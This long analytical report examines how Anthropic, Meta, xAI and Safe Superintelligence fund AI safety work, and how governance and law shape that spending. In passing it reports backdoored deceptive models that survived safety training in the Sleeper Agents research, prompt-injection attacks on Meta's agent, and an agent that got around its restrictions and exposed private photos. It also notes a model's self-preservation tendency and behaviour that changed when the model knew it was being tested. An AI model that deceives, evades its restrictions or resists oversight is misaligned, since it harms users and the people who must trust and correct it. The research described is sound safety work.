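OpenAI's safety teams had to bargain for resources with executives who had other priorities. Anthropic's founders tried to solve this problem by running their own company. All seven had worked at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei was vice president of research and his sister Daniela was vice president of safety and policy. They left in late 2020 and early 2021 to start a company whose stated purpose was to develop AI safely.

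### Why the founders left OpenAI

The usual explanation for Anthropic's founding is a dispute about safety. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the founders were concerned that OpenAI under Sam Altman was not on a path to develop AI safely. In Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, they said they had wanted to build a safety-first company from the ground up. OpenAI declined to comment for that article.

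In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said the group's disagreement with OpenAI was about how to build and sell AI cautiously and honestly. He denied claims by others that the group had objected to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or to selling AI at all, pointing out that he had helped to build GPT-3 and bring it to market. He thought it more productive to start a company with people he trusted than to keep arguing against someone else's vision.

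These accounts come mostly from the people who left, who have a commercial interest in being seen as the safer alternative. But Amodei's denial fits his record. He wrote most of OpenAI's Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, and the Charter argued for staying at the front of capability research. So the founders seem to have kept OpenAI's strategy but lost confidence in the people carrying it out. That makes it hard to separate safety from internal politics as reasons for leaving, because not trusting a leader with a dangerous technology is both a safety objection and a personal one.

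### The case for building frontier models

The founders argued that safety researchers need frontier models to study, that a company needs revenue to pay for such models, and that a careful company at the frontier can push its rivals to adopt higher standards.

Vox described an early example of research that needs a capable model. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, was building a version of the company's Claude model that would deceive its users. It would appear to pursue an ordinary goal, such as answering helpfully, while secretly trying to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether human feedback training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned him not to assume that it would survive, because simple deception might be inefficient and disappear in training. In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper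 Agents* that standard safety training had failed to remove deceptive behaviour they had trained into models. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models, so a laboratory with only small ones would have underestimated the problem.

The need for revenue is harder to reconcile with caution. By its own account, Anthropic had trained an early Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic launched Claude in early 2023, and the two companies have been close competitors since. Its entry gave OpenAI and Google another strong rival, and in the race models described earlier, adding such a rival makes every developer less cautious.

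Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its own that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This order fits the founders' argument that Anthropic could influence rivals' standards. But governments were asking developers for such policies in the same months, so Anthropic's example may have mattered less than the order suggests.

### Alignment research inside the company

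Public figures are too sparse to trace the growth of Anthropic's alignment and interpretability teams. The whole company had around 300 employees in late 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and more than 800 by May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Glass.ai published the only outside count of Anthropic's safety staff, 119 in early 2026, but didn't break it down by team.

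Both teams have had senior advocates. Christopher Olah, who leads interpretability research, co-founded Anthropic. Jan Leike joined within two weeks of resigning from OpenAI, and Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) lists him as head of alignment science. At OpenAI, the Superalignment team lost its influence when Ilya Sutskever stopped working. Anthropic's researchers depend less on one person, because several people who control the company have done this kind of research.

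The only public figure for Anthropic's safety compute comes from one sample week, when 6% of research compute went to safety. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, date that week to July 2026. Superalignment reportedly received 1% to 2% of all OpenAI's compute, not just its research compute. Epoch AI estimates that research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, so 6% of research compute would be about 3.6% of the total. That is roughly two to four times Superalignment's share, but it covers all of Anthropic's safety work, while OpenAI also had other safety teams. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic gave safety a larger share of its compute.

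### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its stated purpose against profit. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss (2026) treats Anthropic and OpenAI as two of the most prominent early examples of companies designed to put a mission before profit. Because this structure leaves directors a lot of discretion, Anthropic added a body to choose some of them.

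This body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that they should be independent enough to balance the public's interests against stockholders'. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. The trustees would also get advance notice of certain important decisions.

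After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors and customers asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, the general counsel, told them it could not. A spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic about the design, thought a similar crisis was still possible. Anthropic needed to reassure investors that the trust would not act suddenly while still convincing the public that it had the power to act.

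*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questioned whether the trust could restrain investors as intended. Anthropic had not published the trust's full terms, and what it had said suggested that stockholders could overrule, change or abolish the trust.

Anthropic changed how power was divided within the company when it went public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of shares. One special share, issued just before the sale, gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters. The table also draws on The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) for the size of the board.

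| Holder | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No general vote, and no direct power over staff |
| Seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on other matters, including the election of the other three directors | Cannot choose the trust's four directors |
| Other employees | A vote on certain limited matters | No vote on anything else through these special shares |
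| Strategic partners with non-voting shares | None, except where the law requires a vote | Shares generally gain a vote only on transfer to an unaffiliated party |
| Public shareholders | One vote per share | Never more than 49.9% of the vote in total |

Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the 50.1% vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, has no vote in this decision.

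If the trustees wanted Anthropic to hold back a model that the founders wanted to release, the trustees could replace their four directors with people who favour waiting, and those four could outvote the other three. A board normally appoints the chief executive, so the new majority could also replace Amodei, although NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* stresses that the trust has no direct power to remove him. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

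That would give employees the deciding role, and most of them probably own shares. In 2023, OpenAI staff with valuable shares helped bring Altman back. Anthropic's employees might choose differently, since many joined because of its mission, but they would not be as disinterested as the trustees are meant to be. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) calls the outcome of a clash between trustees and founders one of the murkier parts of the arrangement.

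The founders have large financial interests too. Their special voting share carries no right to profits, but each founder holds between 241 million and 245 million ordinary shares, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price of $83, each founder's holding is worth about $20 billion. If a delayed release cut the share price by 10%, each would lose about $2 billion on paper.

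The structure therefore keeps investors from voting out founders who choose to be cautious, but it gives less protection against founders who don't. The founders keep control until about three years after their number at the company falls below three. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but sees it as a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

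### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first of the safety frameworks that most frontier developers now have. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More dangerous models needed stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised that if its models became too dangerous for its existing protections, it would pause training until the protections caught up.

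Anthropic weakened the promise before 2026. In October 2024, it reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same danger point without equivalent protection, arguing that it would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level, Anthropic also decided that security at that level didn't have to stop theft by sophisticated insiders.

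Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) describes the change.

| If Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate | Policy of 2023 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| It has a significant lead | It pauses until they are adequate | It delays if it also judges the risk of catastrophe to be significant |
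| A rival is close or ahead | It pauses until they are adequate | It may continue |

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which would set out its goals for better safeguards, and regular Risk Reports on its models. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that stopped would no longer be able to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic also said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest protections without government help.

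Gan's race model supports this argument only in part. In the model, restraint by one company achieved about a quarter of what joint restraint would have. Gan's calculation leaves out the loss of influence that Anthropic feared and any effect a pause might have on governments or the public.

Critics objected that Anthropic had removed the promise in exactly the situation it was meant for. A company with a long lead can wait without losing its position, so it needs a binding rule less than one whose rival is a month behind. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is and how serious the risk is. The old promise had already helped the company win the trust of employees, customers and officials who could not check its safeguards themselves.

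The change is strong evidence that competition weakens safety commitments. Anthropic's founders were more committed to safety than its rivals' founders, and its structure was designed to resist investors, but it still decided that it could not promise to stop while others continued. It gave competition as a reason in its policy, so outsiders don't have to infer this from the timing.

About two weeks before the change, on 9 February, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, where he led research on safeguards against misuse. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values guide actions, in himself and in the organisation, where people faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. Some readers linked his resignation to the new policy. Sharma did not blame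 a particular decision or say that his team lacked staff or compute, so the letter is better evidence of pressure inside the company than of how it divided its budget.

### Safety in the prospectus

A company selling shares has to warn investors about anything that might hurt its profits, which gave Anthropic a legal reason to be frank about the cost of safety. Wang and Soni, who reviewed a draft in September, found no figure for safety spending. Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and said that the returns were unclear and that the company had to divide limited funds among compute, expensive staff and safety. The Los Angeles Times quotes computing and infrastructure costs from the October version but no separate figure for safety.

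Anthropic warned that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if shareholders lost money in the near term, NDTV Profit reports. The September draft also mentioned possible conflict with long-term financial interests, according to The Straits Times. These warnings make it harder for a shareholder to complain later about a cautious decision, but they do not oblige Anthropic to make one. Anthropic has made cautious decisions, including delaying the training of a new model over security concerns and refusing the Pentagon's terms for military use.

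Competition limits such sacrifices. Anthropic told investors that customers' usage, and so its revenue, depends on new models, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. In September it released its most powerful model yet, ten days after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, as The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* points out. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone. He takes its main business plan to be having its models improve their successors, and thinks it expects to lose to rivals if that fails. He also thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety in the filing to sound like a normal company.

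Several of the risk factors concern safety research itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Claude increasingly does Anthropic's research, including its safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. Anthropic also warned that its ability to measure alignment might decline as models get better at concealing their aims. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that if models improve each other quickly, there may be too little time to evaluate them before the next ones arrive. These risks weaken the case for waiting to study more capable models, since those models might also be harder to study.

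Anthropic also acknowledged that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. It has in effect told its investors that it would bear only part of the harm, as the company does in the earlier model of safety spending.

### What the share sale changed

Anthropic completed the sale on 19 November 2026, selling 956 million shares at $83. The founders sold another 23 million of their own. Including $26 billion from a private sale to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, Anthropic received about $105 billion before fees. It had held $131.8 billion at the end of September, so it now had roughly $237 billion.

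This makes restraint more affordable. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second. If Anthropic released nothing new for three months and its revenue stayed level instead of growing another 47%, it would lose about $8 billion in sales, or just over 3% of its cash. A company with that much money can't easily claim that a short delay would bankrupt it, though it might still lose customers for good.

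But The Tech Portal also reports that Anthropic has committed to buy or lease about $895 billion of goods and services, nearly all of them for computing. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion of this within 12 months. Four quarters of sales at the third quarter's level would bring in $67.8 billion, slightly less than those payments, before salaries and other costs. Anthropic can cover the difference from its cash for a while, but it has planned for sales to keep growing. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can stop spending at any time. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply it with compute and compete with it.

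New shareholders can't remove the founders, but the share price can still influence them because staff will watch it when they decide whether to stay. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, while the founders must wait up to a year to sell most of theirs. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. A bad model or a missed release could now reduce the value of employees' shares within hours.

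### Whether safety helps sales

Amodei argues that safety leads to commercial success. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he told Fortune that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster. In its September draft, Anthropic wrote more broadly that the market would reward reliable and secure AI.

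There is some support for this. Observer reported in November 2025 that Claude led the market for language models sold to businesses, with a 32% share. Businesses have good reasons to avoid a model that invents facts or leaks their data. But Claude was also good at writing software, and the market share doesn't show how many customers chose it for its safety. When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz blamed the strength of OpenAI's Astra and customers' dislike of some recent Claude models. He did not suggest that customers had become less interested in safety.

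The claim is most convincing for work that a customer can notice. A bank will pay for a model that follows its instructions, but Hubinger's paperclip experiment had no customer. A bank has little reason to pay extra for research into whether a future model might hide its aims, and it may never find out whether that research was any good.

Sales help pay for safety research, and they can increase spending on it even if its share of the budget stays the same. If 6% of research compute went to safety throughout 2025, that would have been worth about $250 million on Epoch's estimate. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, and at least 73% of its compute went to something other than serving paying customers. If all of that was research, 6% would be about $390 million in six months, or nearly $800 million a year, about three times the 2025 figure.

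They would also have had three times as much capability research to keep up with. Anthropic could have raised safety's share instead of keeping it constant, and the founders' votes protect them if investors object. But a larger share would leave fewer processors for the next model, and Anthropic had already said in version 3.0 how far it was willing to fall behind for safety when a rival was close.

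## Meta, xAI and Safe Superintelligence: three contrasting companies

Anthropic's founders took the danger of AI seriously and still decided they couldn't promise to stop developing it while rivals continued. Meta, xAI and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) differ from Anthropic in belief or in business model. Meta's best-known researcher thought the fear of losing control of AI was mistaken, and Meta makes most of its money from advertising. Elon Musk, who launched xAI in 2023, has warned about AI for more than a decade, but his company started behind its rivals. SSI, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded a month after he left OpenAI, has no product to sell.

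### Meta: doubters with open models

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, argued that language models can't plan or understand the physical world, so they won't lead to a system that could escape control. He expected engineers to design limits into more capable systems as they built them, much as they had made jet engines reliable by improving working engines. On this view, most early alignment research is wasted, because nobody yet knows the design of the systems that will need to be made safe. Others who favour waiting want to study each new language model, but LeCun thought researchers should study a different kind of system.

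Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, calls Meta's approach to safety notably weaker than its competitors' and mentions LeCun's public position on existential risk. But a chief scientist's opinions don't establish how much a company spends on safety, and Meta has not published how it divided money or compute between safety and other work.

Meta also gave models away. It had released some language models in 2022, but ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* describes LLaMA, which came out in 2023, as its first major move into the field. Llama 2 followed that year. Meta let other people download the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model without Meta's filters or retrain it to stop refusing requests. Meta can't monitor or recall these copies, so it has to do its safety work before release, when it chooses the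 training data, trains the model to refuse some requests and tests it. Outsiders can also use the weights to run experiments that they couldn't run on a rival's closed system. Some of Meta's contribution to alignment research therefore happens at universities and doesn't appear in its headcount.

### Two teams that Meta broke up

In September 2022 Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, which considered the harm Meta's own products might do. A vice president had praised the team only a year earlier, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022). ChatGPT had not been released yet, so the race that followed it can't explain the closure.

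In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure. Meta said it did this to "enhance collaboration and proximity to core product development", according to Computing. Meta spokesman Jon Carvill said the company would keep investing in safe AI and that the staff would keep supporting this work across Meta, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*.

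Google and OpenAI later gave much the same reason for moving safety staff. ITPro also describes cuts to similar teams at Microsoft and, after Musk bought it, at X (formerly Twitter). Since companies with very different leaders made similar changes at about the same time, LeCun's doubts were probably not the main cause. Meta's Responsible AI team also covered subjects such as privacy and transparency, so its break-up is weak evidence about alignment research.

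### A framework that now covers loss of control

Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic's. Meta linked the framework to commitments it had signed in May 2024. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control, which Meta added in April 2026. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the loss-of-control section as new.

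In the second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company doesn't try to list every disaster that an uncontrolled system might cause. It asks whether Meta could still do two things:

- Judge a model before release. This fails if new abilities appear faster than staff can test for them, or if the model behaves differently in tests than in use.
- Monitor a model in operation. This fails if the model disables its monitors or learns to evade them.

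If continuing to develop a model could contribute substantially to such a failure, Meta has to stop until safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

The framework also makes a Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for risk assessment. Meta's chief AI officer must provide enough staff, money and compute for "state-of-the-art risk mitigation and assessment". Meta sets no figure, so outsiders can't check this promise any better than they could check OpenAI's 20% pledge. The chief AI officer also supervises the director and approves releases. The promise covers assessing and reducing risks but doesn't explicitly mention long-term research.

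Meta applied the new framework to Muse Spark, the model it put into its Meta AI assistant that month. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the model refused 98% of requests in one test on dangerous biology, more than the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in the comparison. But it scored 47.7 on a test for misaligned behaviour in agents, where lower is better and the OpenAI and Anthropic models scored zero. Meta also acknowledged that the model showed some tendency towards self-preservation in controlled settings. Meta has policed content on its social networks for years, which may have prepared it better for making models refuse dangerous requests than for preventing misaligned behaviour.

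Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta investigated and found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. It released the model, but conceded that behavioural tests alone can't rule out a model sophisticated enough to make its results look credible. Meta's chief scientist had previously dismissed this kind of worry. The company also published an evaluation report for the next version, Muse Spark 1.1.

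### The delay of Muse

On 15 September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security. He meant a personal agent that can send emails, make payments and book travel for its user, though ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes Muse as a model. Meta held the agent back in April and launched it in the United States on 8 September, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*.

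Meta's tests of Muse Spark suggest why a delay made sense. An agent that reads email may obey instructions hidden in a message, an attack known as prompt injection. In one test, such attacks succeeded against Muse Spark 11.7% of the time, compared with 3% or less for its rivals. Meta considered this a future problem because Muse Spark could not yet act through people's connected apps, but the new agent could.

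Even after the delay, Meta employees reported in the week of the launch that the agent had uploaded sensitive information without permission, and others described serious security flaws. In one case an agent got around its restrictions and exposed someone's personal photos. Vishal Shah, a vice president, said that the product had met Meta's minimum requirements and that nobody could promise it would never make a mistake.

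In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), Zuckerberg attributes Meta's caution to its incentives. He argues that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, and that developers face liability for harm. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote. These incentives explain caution about a personal agent well, because much of the harm from a leak falls on Meta's own users, who can leave. Like customer demand at Anthropic, they explain research into less noticeable dangers much less well.

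He also wrote that Meta had committed the "significant majority" of its compute to serving people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself. In Gan's race model, devoting a smaller share of compute to capability research lowers the risk. But the post gives no figures, and Meta may be giving up little, since it earns its money by serving people.

### xAI: a worried founder and a small safety team

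Musk helped found OpenAI partly because he feared unsafe AI. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he also backed Anthropic's call for a slowdown. But he had his own theory of safety, arguing when he launched xAI that an AI trying to understand the universe would spare humanity because it would find people interesting. Someone who believes this may see restrictions on what a model can say as a distraction or even a danger.

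xAI's safety team had only a few people in 2025, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in HuffPost Greece's *Αποκάλυψη Washington Post*. That year Musk pressed staff to increase the number of seconds users stayed active, and the company loosened its filters on sexual content despite internal warnings.

xAI published safety documents well after it released its models. It released its first chatbot, Grok, in November 2023. In May 2025 it postponed a promised safety framework, and in July it released Grok 4 without any safety documentation. Blasting News' *xAI* (2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic called this reckless. xAI published a finished framework and a model card for Grok 4 that August, about six weeks after releasing the model.

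Around the end of 2025, Grok produced thousands of sexualised images within hours, including fake images of children. The European Union and the British regulator Ofcom opened investigations, and California ordered xAI to stop. The company then announced stronger safeguards, HuffPost Greece reports. Pressure from regulators led xAI to change its content safeguards, but there is no sign that it also expanded its alignment research.

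Former employees gave a harsher account in February 2026, after SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced that it would buy xAI. One said that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Former staff also complained that xAI was stuck trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk attributed some departures to a restructuring meant to "improve speed of execution".

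"Zero" is an exaggeration, since xAI had a few safety staff and a published framework. The witnesses were also anonymous and had left unhappy. A former engineer has since alleged that xAI fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports similar testimony to the New York City Council that October. These allegations are unproven but consistent with the small team and the late documents.

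### Safe Superintelligence: no product and few publications

SSI, founded in June 2024, planned to release nothing until it had built superintelligence. It says it will advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead. In principle, this plan removes the quarterly contest for compute that Sutskever's team lost at OpenAI.

Investors have funded the plan so far. SSI had raised more than $3 billion before Nvidia invested in July 2026. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, citing The Information, puts Nvidia's investment at several billion dollars. Neither company disclosed the amount, which probably explains why estimates of SSI's total funding differ. Singh gives $8 billion, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion. According to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's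 SSI to 10x its compute* (2026), SSI expects the deal to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months.

Much less is public about the research. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* reports that in 2025 SSI had about 20 employees and a website with a 223-word mission statement. SSI discouraged staff from mentioning the company on LinkedIn, so a headcount based on online profiles, like Glass.ai's, would miss most of them. Globes reports that the staff had grown to more than 50 by August 2026. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, Sutskever has said the work concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". That could describe alignment research, capability research or both.

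Outsiders can verify that Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has investors, staff and a stated goal, but not how much alignment research it does. SSI could spend half of $8 billion on alignment ($4 billion) or 6% of it ($480 million) without contradicting anything it has published. The 6% figure is the share of research compute that Anthropic reported for safety in one week.

SSI's freedom from product pressure may not last. Globes also reports that investors want a product, and relays an unconfirmed rumour that the company is about to present its first model. Even without customers to please, SSI still has to persuade investors to pay for more compute.

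### Belief, timing and revenue

| | Meta | xAI | SSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' view of loss of control | LeCun dismissed it; the company has tested for it since 2026 | Musk considers AI dangerous | Sutskever built the company around the problem |
| Main entry into language models | LLaMA, early 2023 | Grok, late 2023 | None confirmed |
| Main source of money | Advertising | Investors, then SpaceX | Investors |
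| Visible safety work | Detailed framework and test reports | Small team in 2025, late documents | Almost none |

Leaders' beliefs alone don't predict how much safety work outsiders can see. Musk has been far more worried about AI than LeCun, yet Meta has documented its tests in much more detail than xAI. Musk's beliefs may still have mattered, because a person can fear AI but reject the usual ways of making it safe.

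The date of market entry explains little about Meta and xAI. LLaMA and Grok came out nine months apart, or about a year and a half if we count from Meta's earlier models of 2022. Being behind rivals might matter more, and former xAI staff describe pressure to catch up. But Meta delayed its agent even though Meta's Muse Spark also trailed rivals on several tests of ability.

Dependence on revenue is the explanation that best fits the contrast between Meta and xAI. Meta could pay for a five-month delay out of its advertising income, while xAI was trying to win users for a product that had little else to attract investors. But Meta is also much larger and has dealt with regulators for longer, and either difference could explain its fuller documentation. SSI has no revenue, but it can't be used to test these explanations because nobody outside the company knows how much alignment research it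 has chosen to do.

Three companies are also too few to tell three possible causes apart. Even if SSI published its figures and all three companies could be ranked by alignment spending, a factor unrelated to spending would match that ranking by chance one time in six. With three unrelated factors, the chance that at least one would match is 42%.

Following a single company over time avoids some of these difficulties. Between February 2025 and April 2026, Meta's income still came from advertising, but LeCun left, a new superintelligence group took over its main models, and the company added loss of control to its safety framework. This fits the idea that Meta had left the subject out because its leaders didn't believe in the risk. But models also became more capable in those months, and California and the European Union began to require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks,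 so Meta might have needed the new section whatever its leaders believed.

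## Government policy: what it required, rewarded and discouraged

Meta added a section on loss of control three months after California's disclosure law took effect. If other companies also chose their safety work partly to suit officials, we would expect them to have worked most on the subjects governments asked about, and to have done less when governments lost interest.

### Promises, an executive order and its revocation

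On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, to protect model weights from theft, and to share information about risks. They also promised research on social harms such as bias and loss of privacy. The commitments set no budget for this work. OpenAI had announced its Superalignment team and 20% pledge 16 days earlier, so the pledge did not depend on the commitments, though officials had been meeting the companies since the spring.

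President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and hand over the results of their safety tests. Developers did not need permission to train or release a model. The government also set up a US AI Safety Institute, which in August 2024 reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release.

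President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. That June his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still tests models by agreement with developers. But the administration told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to examine foreign AI systems, and to resist foreign rules that burden American companies. This gave it little scope to study dangers that nobody had yet observed, which are the subject of much long-term alignment research.

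Companies kept publishing safety frameworks after the revocation, and twelve published or updated one in 2025. Many had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google released its tougher framework that month, and Meta released its first. Companies seem to respond to a public deadline even when nobody can punish them for missing it. But a framework costs far less than a large block of processors, so this is weak evidence that governments affected research budgets.

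### What binding law requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained using more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this group. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their main duties to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have yearly revenue above $500 million.

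| Law | Disclosure | Process | Outside audit | Minimum spending | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documents for regulators; reports of serious incidents | Test models, reduce severe risks and secure the model | No general duty | None | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Public safety framework; report on each new model; most serious incidents within 15 days | Follow the published framework | None | None | January 2026 |
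| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | Similar to California's | None | None | January 2027 |

Illinois has added a frontier law of its own, SB 315.

None of the three laws in the table specifies how much a company must spend on safety. They can still raise spending, because someone has to do the required work, which is mostly running tests and writing reports. A company could comply without funding any research into supervising systems that people can't check.

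The EU can fine developers far more than California can. Its maximum is 3% of a developer's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of annual sales at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 would be about $2 billion, more than twice the rough estimate of $800 million a year for its safety compute. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's sales at that rate. A fine that small would hardly affect a company's budget, though the company might still worry about the publicity.

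SB 53 also lets California penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. This makes published promises more reliable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause eight weeks after the law took effect. The company cited competition, and no public evidence shows that the law influenced the decision.

The subjects these laws cover match some of the companies' choices. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, names four severe risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework three months before the final code came out in July 2025. It then signed the code, so it has to consider manipulation again for models it offers in Europe. Meta refused to sign but remains bound by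 the Act.

A different kind of law could make companies pay according to the risk they create. Trout proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer that the developers own jointly. Such an insurer would have an incentive to inspect its members and fund safety research.

### SB 1047 and the companies' lobbying

In 2024 California nearly adopted a stricter law, SB 1047, which would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued them.

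Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, so it could leave out small models used in dangerous settings and give the public false confidence. Supporters thought size was a reasonable criterion because the largest models were the most likely to have new and dangerous abilities.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that Congress should set such rules for the whole country. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. It kept the requirement to publish a safety plan but dropped the yearly audit. The three companies' opposition to SB 1047 fits the incentive explanation, since the bill would have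 held them responsible for more of the harm they might cause.

Since then, much of the industry's lobbying has aimed at replacing state laws with one national rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that different state rules would burden companies that operate nationwide. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

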